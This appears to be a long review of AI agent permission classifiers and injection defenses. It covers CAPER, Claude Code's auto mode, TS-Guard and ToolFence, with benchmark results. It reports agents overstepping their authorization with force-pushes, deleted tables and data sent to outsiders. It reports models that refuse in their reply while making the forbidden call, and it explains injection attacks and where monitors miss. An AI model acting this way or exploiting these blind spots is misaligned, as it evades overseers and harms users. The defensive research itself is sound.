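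The CAPER system runs a command to observe its effects before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated environment, cuts off outbound network access, runs the command and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason, so that the agent can try something safer.

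The comparison used one agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, throughout, and each system ran each task once.

| System | Basis for the decision | Harmful command blocked | Safe twin blocked | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step | None | – | – | 71.6% |
| CARE | Fixed rules on the command, with a language model for doubtful cases | 2.0% | 2.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | Request and command | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.6% |
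| Claude Code's auto mode, with a substitute classifier | User's messages and the agent's calls | 3.9% | 3.9% | 62.7% |
| TS-Guard | Request, history and command | 8.8% | 8.8% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Request, command and a written policy | 14.7% | 15.7% | 62.7% |
| YoloFS | The agent reviews file changes afterwards | Never blocks | Never blocks | 35.3% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | Observed effects and the conversation | 62.7% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
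| CAPER | Observed effects and the conversation | 84.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% |

As the formula predicts, recall and the false-positive rate are equal for four of the five systems that decide from text, and differ by one task out of 102 for the fifth. Both rates are zero for Qwen3Guard because it blocked nothing. By contrast, CAPER blocked 86 of the harmful commands and one of the twins.

The harm column does not equal one minus recall, because the agent sometimes avoided the danger on its own. With no approval step, 28% of the dangerous tasks ended without harm. TS-Guard did worse than no guard. It blocked 39% of the commands the agent proposed, but blocked the harmful command in only 9 of 102 tasks. Perhaps it often stopped the agent from inspecting the tool before running it.

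Wu and colleagues also varied what CAPER's approver could read. With the command alone, it blocked every twin whose command was `./run.sh` or `./tool`, and very few of those whose command was `make go`. Its decisions depended on how the command looked, the only information it had. Adding the whole conversation cut harm from 44.1% to 17.6% but raised false blocks from 52.0% to 61.8%. The same model then predicted the effects beforehand from the command and whatever files it could open. Adding this prediction cut harm further to 3.9% but left false blocks at 61.8%, and the approver blocked every twin with a compiled tool, whose code the model could not read. Only the observed effects brought false blocks down to 1.0%.

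An approver that sees a command's effects can still judge them badly, however. When a weaker model was the approver, showing it the observed effects reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. YoloFS gives the agent much the same file information after each command and leaves it to undo any damage. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of the 36 runs in which it reversed nothing ended in harm.

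The 62.7% harm rate for auto mode does not measure the product as Anthropic ships it, because Wu and colleagues ran the official Claude Code program with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna in place of Anthropic's classifier model. A different model could well be stricter and block more. But auto mode's classifier does not receive the output of tools, so on these pairs any model in that position would have to block the twins about as often as the harmful commands. CAPER's approver was also gpt-5.6-luna, and inside Claude Code, with the same agent and judging model, CAPER reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

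The labels are also open to dispute, because the user in these tasks names the command to run and so, read literally, has authorized it, whatever it does. Wu and colleagues count an effect outside the scope of the task as a violation. This seems right, because a request to deploy a project is not permission to erase part of it. But someone who labels calls rather than their consequences could say that auto mode correctly allowed an authorized command.

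CAPER covers only shell commands, and it cannot undo anything that leaves the isolated environment. Its lead is largest on a benchmark that its designers also built. It would not help with the payroll request either, because the export has the same effects whether the manager or the contractor asks for it, and the missing fact is who asked.

### Refusals that accompany forbidden calls

A classifier can also miss an unauthorized call because it checks the wrong text. Many guards check the agent's written reply, on the assumption that an agent that refuses a request in writing won't carry it out. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested that assumption in *Mind the GAP* on six models, all of which now have successors: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

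The models worked with simulated tools in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had seven scenarios that involved seeking restricted data and two legitimate ones as controls. Most of the restricted-data scenarios used a jailbreak, a prompt meant to talk a model out of its safety rules. Cartagena and Teixeira varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. One version was neutral, one told the model to verify authorization before each call, and one encouraged it to use tools freely. They also used two wordings of each task, three levels of monitoring and three repetitions, which produced 17,420 usable runs in total.

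A run counted as a "GAP" case if the model attempted a forbidden call and its final reply both refused the request and contained none of the planted personal data. The paper describes the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but the scored refusal comes after the last tool call. In some runs, the model may have switched to refusing only after it had sent the query and read the data.

Under the neutral prompt, 21% of GPT-5.2's runs in the restricted scenarios were GAP cases, compared with 2% to 8% for the other models. Its rate rose to 28% under the tool-encouraging prompt, where 211 of its 266 clean refusals (79.3%) accompanied a forbidden call. That share was 7.2% for Claude and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models. Telling the models to verify authorization helped, but 219 GAP cases remained, including some from every model. Nearly half of these were in the legal scenarios,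 where mentions of privilege and confidentiality reliably triggered a refusal in the reply.

In some GPT-5.2 runs, the reply masked Social Security numbers, birth dates or login credentials with placeholders, while the arguments of the tool call contained the real values. To a classifier given only the reply, these runs would have looked like careful handling of private data.

These results give a rough idea of $s$ for a detector that reads only the final reply and lets refusals pass. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 69% of the restricted runs. GAP cases made up 21% of the restricted runs, or about 30% of those with a forbidden attempt, so the detector's ceiling would be close to the 70% in the worked example. For the other five models, GAP cases made up between 5% and 11% of the runs with a forbidden attempt. These shares are minimums, because in other runs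 the reply neither refused nor exposed any planted data, so it might also have looked harmless.

A related study, *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), compared separate runs of five openly available models on 2,304 prompts. Each request appeared once as plain chat and twice with tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call when ordinary tools were available. The prompts with tools named those tools, so the wording differed slightly. The finding concerns a different mistake, treating a model's refusals in a chat test as a forecast of its actions.

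### How many unauthorized cases have a twin?

Reading the tool call is enough to detect much of the unauthorized use in *Mind the GAP*. Cartagena and Teixeira scored forbidden calls with short programs that looked only at the tool's name and, in some fields, its arguments. On the legitimate control tasks, these programs raised a false alarm in 3.8% of runs. They worked this well because the benchmark forbade certain calls outright. Its tool descriptions labeled the data as sensitive, and its rules counted any such call as a violation. The benchmark has no payroll manager who may make the same call as the contractor, so $s$ is close to zero for a detector that reads calls. In YoloFS-Ext, $s$ is 100% because every dangerous task has a twin. Both values result from how the benchmarks were designed, so neither is an estimate for a real office.

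Many real violations do show signs in the text. In Anthropic's example of a blocked software deployment, the agent's second attempt included the option that skips the check. Gupta and colleagues' rules flag calls that leave a required approval field empty or fill it with a phrase such as "skip_approval". Such a field puts part of the grant into the call, though an invented ticket number may look like a real one. Some unauthorized calls are also malformed. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a rule-based guard that rejects calls with unknown tools, missing fields or impossible values, as well as calls that violate a written policy. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the guard reduced the share of runs that a judge flagged from 9.7% to 5.6%. On a second benchmark, which includes attacks, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands.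 It stops such calls by default, so the 13% measures its uncertainty, not $s$.

Wu and colleagues' second benchmark, SABER, is closer to a mixed case. It has 682 shell tasks with a wide range of harms, some visible in the command and some not, and no deliberate twins. Without approval, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm. The five text-based systems reduced this to between 14.8% and 18.8%, and CAPER reduced it to 6.7%. These figures use Wu and colleagues' corrected scoring rules; under the original rules, CAPER's figure is 9.0% and the best text-based system's is 16.0%. Checking the text therefore prevented some of the harm, and checking observed effects prevented considerably more. The difference does not directly give a value of $s$, because a text-based system can also miss harm that is plainly visible in the text.

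A measured recall does put an upper limit on $s$. Rearranging the earlier inequality gives

$$s \;\leq\; \frac{1 - R}{1 - F_{\text{twin}}}$$

Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions. At most about 17% of the cases in that set therefore had safe twins, provided the classifier's false-positive rate of 0.4% also holds for the twins. The estimate is loose because the set has only 52 cases, and it applies only to that classifier's input and that collection of incidents. A simple text model does well on some test sets, which also limits the share of cases with safe twins ($s$) in those sets, but the limit applies to real use only if the test cases resemble real ones.

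To measure $s$ in a particular office, someone would have to check how many confirmed unauthorized calls have an authorized counterpart with the same visible input. The logs will contain only some of these counterparts, so the count is a lower bound. They would also have to repeat the measurement whenever the detector's input changes, for instance when developers add the agent's history or a written list of permissions. The contractor's request, "Export the payroll table", has an authorized counterpart if the classifier reads only that text, but not if it also receives a reliable record of who typed the request and what that person may do.

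## How does a deployed permission classifier work, and what does it miss?

Anthropic has published which inputs it chose to give the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, its reasons, and the resulting error rates, so auto mode is a good case to examine in detail.

Before auto mode, Claude Code by default asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users who tired of the prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that needs configuring for each new capability, or switch off all the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* offered a middle option, at first as a research preview for Team subscribers. Anthropic's account of the design is dated 25 March 2026.

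### Three tiers

Suppose a user asks the agent to find out why a test fails and fix it. The agent reads the test file, edits a source file and runs the test from the command line. Auto mode handles each of these three calls differently.

Reading the file belongs to the first tier. Claude Code always allows tools that cannot change anything, such as tools for reading files, searching text and navigating code. Users can add their own rules, such as one allowing a code formatter. Auto mode suspends blanket rules, which are common. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of active command-line users allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for Python or another interpreter that allow nearly as much.

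The edit belongs to the second tier. Claude Code allows changes to files inside the project folder without running the classifier, because the user can review them through version control, which records successive versions of a project. Some protected files are an exception, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*.

The third tier covers everything else: shell commands, web requests, connections to outside services, file operations outside the project and the creation of further agents. A second language model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and is now Sonnet 5 by default, decides whether each call may run. The test command goes to this classifier unless the user has a narrow rule that allows it.

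The first two tiers save time, but the classifier can't catch an unauthorized call that never reaches it. Anthropic acknowledges that a narrow rule can let a destructive argument through without review, and offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier but adds some delay. Auto mode's recall should therefore be measured over all unauthorized calls, including those that skip the classifier, and not only over the calls the classifier reviews.

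### What the classifier receives

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose and the results of its tools. If $u$ now stands for all of the user's messages so far and $a_i$ for the agent's $i$-th action, the classifier computes

$$y_t = f(u, a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

The results $o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}$, which Mou and colleagues' detector receives as part of the history, are missing.

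Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent's arguments can't cause a bad decision. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier, or that it certainly owns the file it is about to delete, and a classifier given these claims might allow the action because of them.

Tool results are withheld from the classifier for a different reason, which is that an attacker's text usually enters through them. Suppose a file instructs the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent tries to comply. The classifier can flag the call without seeing the file, because the user did not ask the agent to send passwords to an outside address. A separate filter scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attack. A successful injection would have to get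 past that filter and then lead the agent to propose a call that looks acceptable to the classifier, which never sees the injected text.

Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier to protect against injection, and accepts the stated drawback that the classifier can't tell where a value in a call came from. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a list of the user's own jobs or may have made it up. The classifier sees the same messages and calls in both cases.

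Anthropic also tested adding the agent's prose and the tool results to the classifier's input, and the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions. The company's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the classifier. This is plausible, but the company reports the two additions together, without figures, so adding tool results alone might still have helped. A variant that received only tool calls blocked too much.

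Withholding tool results also limits how well the classifier can judge code. It is instructed to assess what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. It can read a script the agent wrote, because the text is in an earlier tool call, but the text of a script already in the project would appear only in a tool result, which the classifier doesn't see. In one case from Wu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to update a database by running `make migrate`, which in that project also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly the one the user had named. CAPER, which runs a command before judging it, recorded that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the command. As in the study's other tests of auto mode, an OpenAI model stood in for Anthropic's classifier.

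Delegation creates a similar problem. When an agent hands work to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in the instruction looks authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the handover, while it is still recognizable as the first agent's choice. When the second agent returns its work, the classifier reviews that agent's actions again in case an injection has hijacked it.

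### Two stages and three test sets

Most calls pass the classifier's fast, cautious first stage, so Anthropic pays for the slower reasoning of the second only occasionally.

Anthropic tested this arrangement in March 2026 on three sets of cases.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
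| 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, many of them disguised | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can cancel a flag but can't add one. If the first stage has recall $R_1$ and the second keeps a share $k$ of its correct flags, the recall of both together is

$$R = k R_1$$

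On the overeager actions, $R_1$ is 93.4% and $R$ is 83%, so $k$ is about 89%. The same calculation for false positives gives 0.4 / 8.5, or about 5%. The second stage therefore cancels about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct ones. On the synthetic data-theft cases, it cancels about 4% of the correct alarms.

Misses rise from three or four to about nine among the 52 overeager actions, and from 18 to 57 among the 1,000 thefts. (A 6.6% miss rate on 52 actions is 3.4 misses, so the rate is presumably an average over several runs.) The second stage reasons longer about the same text, so it can't recover what the first stage missed or separate safe twins from unsafe actions.

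The contents of the two sets could explain the difference between 17% and 5.7%. A call that sends data out usually includes its destination, and few user messages could plausibly authorize it. An overeager action serves the user's task, so the classifier has to work out how far the user's permission extends. The synthetic cases may also be easier. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is very uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases.

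Anthropic describes the 10,000 cases behind the 0.4% false-positive rate as actual Claude Code tool calls, but it doesn't specify whether they include calls that the first two tiers would allow automatically. If half were file reads and project edits that could not trigger an alarm, the false-positive rate among the calls the classifier judges would be 0.8%.

### "Clean up the PR"

Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the danger, whether a deletion, an infrastructure change or overwritten history, but had then treated something the user said as consent to it.

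In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "Clean up the PR" and an agent responds with a force-push. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before it joins the main code. Suppose this one has nine untidy commits, or saved changes, and the agent combines them into one. The agent's local history no longer matches the copy on the server, so the server rejects an ordinary upload. The agent then proposes a force-push, which replaces the server's copy with the local one. If a colleague has added a commit to the same branch since the agent last checked, the force-push can erase that commit.

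The classifier's instructions tell it to check the block rules first. There are more than twenty by default, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The call matches the rule against force-pushing over history. The classifier then looks for an exception, such as the one for pushing to the session's working branch, which was presumably meant for ordinary pushes. Finally, it considers what the user authorized, and it gets this step wrong. A grant has to cover the actor, the resource, the purpose and the action. The user's request to "Clean up the PR" covers the first three, since the agent is working on that pull request and combining the commits does tidy it. But it doesn't cover the action, because the user never mentioned overwriting the shared copy.

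In a second pattern Anthropic describes, the user approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treats that approval as continuing permission. For example, a user might let the agent force-push one branch, and the agent might later force-push another. In both patterns, the classifier finds what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence" but does not check whether the approval covers everything the action could damage.

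These misses differ from the `make migrate` case, where the decisive fact was absent from the input. On a strict reading, the classifier had all it needed, because "Clean up the PR" does not mention a force-push, and a better classifier could catch every such case. On a purposive reading, the label depends on what the user meant. An experienced programmer may want the commits combined and know that this takes a force-push, while a colleague who types the same words may only want the spelling corrected. The classifier receives the same request from both, but only the programmer has authorized the force-push. How much of the 17% a better model could eliminate therefore depends partly on how Anthropic labels the cases.

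In March, Anthropic had tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its later documentation gives more explicit rules. Under these rules, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. An approval also has to name whatever makes the action dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough without the branch. Each approval covers one action unless the user grants standing permission. These rules address both patterns, but a language model still has to apply them, and the March instructions already told it to treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. The rules also inconvenience the experienced programmer, because the classifier should now block the force-push until they ask for it by name.

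The classifier's task is easier when the request is specific. In a case Anthropic reported in August, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The contradiction was visible in the text of the request and the call, and auto mode caught it.

### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the run continues. The agent receives the refusal as if it were a tool result, along with an instruction to look for a safer path. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, which makes even a fairly cautious classifier tolerable in long sessions.

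After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In March, Anthropic described this as a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. At that time, Claude Code stopped if no user was present. In unattended runs, the agent now keeps working, but the blocked action still does not go ahead.

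The limit matters because a persistent agent gets several chances. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. This is not a realistic estimate, because the classifier receives much the same text each time and the agent has instructions not to repeat itself, but it illustrates why recall per call can overstate the protection over a whole run. Removing the limit from unattended runs therefore reduces protection, though it spares users from finding a long job abandoned over three false alarms.

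False alarms are also correlated. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the organization's systems. It trusts only the project folder and the code servers connected to that folder when the session began, so it may repeatedly block uploads to a company's own storage until someone adds that storage to the settings. Users can also approve a blocked action from a list and let the agent retry it.

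### What changed between August and October 2026

The biggest change was to make auto mode the default, which gives the classifier no new information. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, citing tests in which auto mode caught dangerous commands far more often than human reviewers did. An update of 22 October extended this to most Claude apps on those plans from the following week. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), the documentation on 12 November listed auto mode as the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. The exceptions are automated runs, organizations with special settings for American health-privacy law, and sessions whose settings disable it.

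In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode to people who would otherwise skip the permission prompts. It said the mode was arguably a step backward for people who carefully review every action. Those reviewers now start in auto mode too, and so depend on the classifier, unless they or their administrator have chosen otherwise. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

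Hard denials don't add information either, but they avoid the consent problem. Sending code or secrets to outsiders is now in a category that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user has said, so a vague remark can no longer pass as permission. A user who wants it done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Other block rules allow exceptions, and Anthropic warns that an individual developer's exception can override an organization's ordinary block rule. This departs from the principle that the narrowest permission should prevail. An organization that wants a firm limit has to make it a hard denial or set a separate rule that Claude Code enforces before the classifier runs.

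Some rules have also become looser. In March, the default rules blocked direct pushes to the main branch and made an exception only for the session's working branch. The current documentation allows ordinary pushes to almost any branch of the project, including the default one, though the classifier still checks what they contain. Blocking the same push can therefore be correct under the March rules and a false alarm under the current ones.

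The text often doesn't show whether a repository is public or private. An upload that is routine when it goes to the team's private repository is a leak when it goes to a public one, and the command may look identical. Anthropic added repository visibility, along with the state of the repository and rules on handling data, after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that the classifier missed. The August announcement describes a check of whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

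According to Anthropic's configuration guide, however, the classifier assumes that a repository is private unless its address and name indicate otherwise or the conversation contains evidence the classifier can read that it is public. If the agent looks up the repository's status, the answer is a tool result, which the classifier does not receive in the checks that Claude Code itself sends. So the new rule sometimes relies on this assumption. The damage is limited because secrets and personal data are not acceptable even in a private repository.

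The clearest improvement involves Git, the version-control program that most software projects use. Its command `git reset --hard` discards any changes that the user has not yet saved as a commit, which may be nothing or a day's work. A classifier that reads only the command can't distinguish these cases. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now runs `git status` before such commands and informs the classifier whether there are uncommitted changes. The surrounding software runs this fixed check, so the information doesn't depend on what the agent has read, and the classifier doesn't have to receive the rest of the tool results.

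Even so, git status shows what the command would destroy but can't show whether the user would mind. Anthropic addressed this in a separate release with a rule that blocks these commands unless the user asked to discard local work.

The classifier can also lose context during a long session. If a user says "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. It rereads the restriction from the conversation at every check because Claude Code doesn't store it as a rule, so the restriction may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore advises users who want a guarantee to write a deny rule, which Claude Code keeps outside the conversation and applies before the classifier runs.

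## What does a detector gain from the agent's history or a written list of permissions?

A deny rule in Claude Code is reliable because software compares each call with something the user wrote down. The classifier that runs afterwards has to infer from the conversation what the user permitted. Developers who want fewer misses can give a model more of the agent's history to read, or they can write down more of the permissions and have software enforce them.

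In principle, more history can't hurt. Suppose a detector receives the input $x$ and developers add further material $h$. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the inputs of unauthorized and authorized cases, which limits how far recall can exceed the false-positive rate. Then

$$d(x) \leq d(x, h)$$

because a detector that receives both can always ignore $h$. How much $d$ grows depends on whether $h$ contains the missing fact. An earlier message in which the contractor mentions the broken printers would help to separate the two payroll exports, but fifty earlier database queries probably wouldn't. Real models also can't always ignore what they should: Anthropic's classifier did worse with a fuller transcript.

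### A guard that reads the history

TS-Guard, the guard model that Mou and colleagues trained, uses the agent's earlier actions and their results to judge each proposed call. It predicts, in order, whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a third party's attack, and whether the call is safe. During training, the model lost a third of its reward for each wrong prediction.

Their benchmark, TS-Bench, takes agent runs from existing safety datasets and labels each step as safe, controversial or unsafe. In the results below, controversial steps count as unsafe. The AgentHarm steps mainly test harmful requests from users, ASB adds prompt injections and harmful tools, and AgentDojo consists of ordinary tasks with injections planted in what the agent reads. Each cell gives recall followed by the false-positive rate, which is calculated from the paper's accuracy, recall and class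 counts.

| Guard | AgentHarm (731 steps) | ASB (5,237 steps) | AgentDojo (1,220 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 97% / 46% | 94% / 4% | 89% / 7% |
| GPT-4o | 96% / 78% | 60% / 29% | 100% / 62% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 96% / 91% | 52% / 37% | 97% / 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% / 88% | 84% / 78% | 99% / 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% / 23% | 27% / 9% | 92% / 25% |
| Safiron | 32% / 17% | 33% / 31% | 56% / 23% |
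| Llama Guard 3 | 81% / 18% | 15% / 8% | 22% / 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 85% / 31% | 8% / 3% | 2% / 1% |

On AgentDojo, TS-Guard catches about a tenth fewer unsafe steps than GPT-4o but raises far fewer false alarms. Mou and colleagues observe that many guards flag harmless calls once an injection appears anywhere in the history. Those guards mostly use the extra context to detect an attempted attack, without checking whether the agent is following it.

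Training seems to matter more here than access to the history. TS-Guard started from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, which flags nearly everything without TS-Guard's training. The ASB result probably overstates TS-Guard's performance somewhat, because its training data included three other ASB domains, but it also did well on AgentDojo, which was not in its training data.

TS-Guard is weakest on AgentHarm, where it flags almost half of the safe steps as unsafe. Perhaps a harmful request makes every later step look suspicious, even a harmless search. These labels also mark whether a step is safe, which depends only partly on whether it was permitted.

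A long history can reveal risks that emerge only across several steps. TraceSafe, a 2026 benchmark that Jiao and Anderson describe, tests existing guards on complete tool-calling trajectories that include such risks. But a long history doesn't help if the decisive fact isn't in it. In Wu and colleagues' tests with build scripts, TS-Guard received the history and failed to distinguish harmful commands from their safe counterparts.

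A guard that has read the history can also return an explanation to the agent when it flags an action. Mou and colleagues compared two ways of using TS-Guard with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo. LlamaFirewall, which also filters inputs, ends the run when it detects an attack. TS-Flow, their own method, returns the guard's reasoning so the agent can choose another action. Attack success fell from 56.2% without a guard to about 1% with either method. The agent completed 20.8% of the users' tasks with LlamaFirewall and 42.8% with TS-Flow, compared with 26.9% without a guard. In another test, attack success was 7% when the agent received the full explanation and 26% when it received only the safety rating.

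### When a legitimate lookup resembles an attack

Some guards use the history to find out what caused a call, and treat the call as suspicious if the cause was text from outside the conversation. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows the weakness of this approach with a bank transfer. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The tool's answer has to influence the transfer, even though the user chose the recipient. If planted text changes the recipient to Mallory, outside information has also influenced the call, so influence alone doesn't distinguish the two transfers.

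CausalArmor, one guard of this type, removes each source of information in turn and estimates how much that source supported the proposed call. It then computes a margin

$$m = s_{\text{user}} - s_{\text{outside}}$$

where $s$ is the support from each side. A lower margin looks more like an attack. The guard's code was not available, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt this score from its published description, using two open models, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, to compute it.

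They constructed 24 cases, six each for sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. In one version of each case, the user supplied a required value, such as the account number, and in another, a legitimate tool supplied it. The permission, the call and its intended effect stayed the same, but the margin moved toward "attack" in all 24 cases with both models. On average, this harmless change moved the margin further than changing the call to an unauthorized one.

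The unauthorized calls still received more suspicious scores overall, but the scores didn't separate the two groups well. A threshold that flagged none of the authorized calls caught 12 of 48 unauthorized calls with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

AttriGuard instead runs the agent a second time with the influence of outside text weakened. If the second run produces exactly the same call, AttriGuard allows it. Otherwise, a further review usually decides whether to allow it. Ahad and colleagues ran each of the 24 cases ten times with an authorized call and ten times with an unauthorized one.

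| | Authorized calls | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 240 | 240 |
| Passed automatically | 70 | 138 |
| Reached the review | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the review | 112 (66% of those reviewed) | 86 (85% of those reviewed) |
| Blocked in all | 113 (47%) | 87 (36%) |

(One call in each group took neither of these routes, and AttriGuard blocked it.)

The review itself is stricter with unauthorized calls, as it should be. But the share of calls that the review blocks is the product of two rates:

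$$P(\text{blocked by review}) = P(\text{reviewed}) \times P(\text{blocked} \mid \text{reviewed})$$

For unauthorized calls this is 42% × 85%, or 36%, and for authorized calls it is 70% × 66%, or 47%. More than half of the unauthorized calls never reached the review because the shadow run had produced the same call. The experiment doesn't establish why it did, but the planted text may still have influenced the shadow run.

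The results don't establish that AttriGuard blocks authorized calls more often than unauthorized ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 36.3 percentage points fewer blocks of unauthorized calls to 14.6 points more. The interval is wide because there are only 24 separate cases, and ten runs of one case provide less information than ten different cases. Treating all 480 runs as independent would give a misleading interval of roughly 2 to 20 points fewer blocks, which excludes zero.

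So the data don't show whether AttriGuard blocks unauthorized calls more or less often than authorized ones in such cases. They are evidence against a large advantage, since even at the favorable end of the interval, recall would exceed the false-positive rate by only about 15 points. The researchers constructed these cases to be hard, so neither rate is an estimate for ordinary use.

AttriGuard reduced unauthorized results when Ahad and colleagues let agents finish 14 ordinary tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's instruction, the unauthorized result occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized calls, and after 12 of them the agent went on to do what the user had authorized. But it also blocked nine authorized calls, and in all nine cases the user didn't get the authorized result.

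A guard that reasons about the meaning of the outside text can have similar trouble. AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorized calls and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones when the outside text agreed with the user. When the text conflicted with the user, AgentWatcher flagged all 48 calls, although the user's permission had not changed.

### Turning a request into permissions

A detector that checks a call against written permissions doesn't need to determine what influenced the call. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, while planted text tells the agent to pay Mallory. Both calls use the payment tool and the same amount, so a list of permitted tools would allow both.

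ToolFence prepares for this before the agent starts. A separate language model reads the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, but no emails, web pages or tool results, so planted text can't reach it. It writes a list of typed permissions, which specify the kind of effect and the allowed source of each argument. Simplified, the one for this payment would be:

```
tool:       send_money
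effect:     financial
recipient:  BillPay  (exact value from the request)
amount:     100      (exact value from the request)
uses:       1
```

A permission can restrict a value that the request doesn't state. If the user asks the agent to pay whoever a certain bill names, the permission can require the recipient to come from a specified field in the result of reading that bill. The permission can let the agent choose arguments that carry no authority.

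When the agent proposes a call $c$, ordinary software checks it against a permission $\gamma$ without consulting a language model:

$$\text{allow}(c, \gamma) \iff S \wedge T \wedge B \wedge (\kappa > 0)$$

$S$ means that the task has reached the right stage, $T$ means that the tool and its effect match, and $B$ means that every restricted argument has a permitted value from a permitted source. $\kappa$ is the number of uses left. The payment to BillPay passes, but the payment to Mallory fails on $B$. A second payment to BillPay fails on $\kappa$ because the software reserves the only use before it sends the first payment.

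The initial list may omit a legitimate step, such as searching a drive for the file that the user wants to attach. ToolFence then sends the proposed call to another isolated model, which decides whether the user's request requires that call. If the model approves the call, the software adds a permission, and the agent has to propose the call again. ToolFence can reuse the form of an approved permission in later sessions, but not its values.

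Under this arrangement, a tool result in the agent's history can supply a value but can't create a permission. The transfer therefore isn't suspicious just because Alice's account number came from a banking tool.

However, ToolFence relies on the user's request. If the contractor types "Export the payroll table", the first model would presumably write a permission for the export, unless the company's own rules exclude it. The fourteen payment reminders would be easier to stop, because a request for a summary shouldn't produce a permission to send email, so the reminders would go to the reviewing model.

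Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with 11 other defenses. These are some of their results with the model Qwen3-max as the agent. AgentLAB spreads each attack over many steps.

| Defense | Method | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentLAB | Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.2% | 76.3% | 66.3% |
| PromptArmor | Removes suspicious text | 0.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
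| AttriGuard | Tests for outside influence | 0.0% | 38.1% | 61.2% |
| CaMeL | Tracks the source of all data | 0.0% | 35.2% | 43.1% |
| ToolFence | Enforces typed permissions | 0.0% | 29.4% | 64.3% |

On 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence took 10.3 seconds on average, 1.63 times as long as the unprotected agent. CaMeL took 81.7 seconds, or 12.95 times as long. The better defenses have similar AgentDojo scores. On AgentLAB, nearly three in ten attacks succeed against ToolFence.

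Another experiment compared enforced permissions with classification more directly. On ASB with a Llama 3.3 agent, 45.4% of attacks succeeded without a defense, 7.0% when a language model judged every call against the user's request, and 5.1% with ToolFence. The agent completed 42.0% of tasks under attack with the judge and 44.3% with ToolFence. So the judge alone provided most of the protection. The two defenses differed more in running time, which was 3.6 times the unprotected agent's with the judge and 1.8 times with ToolFence.

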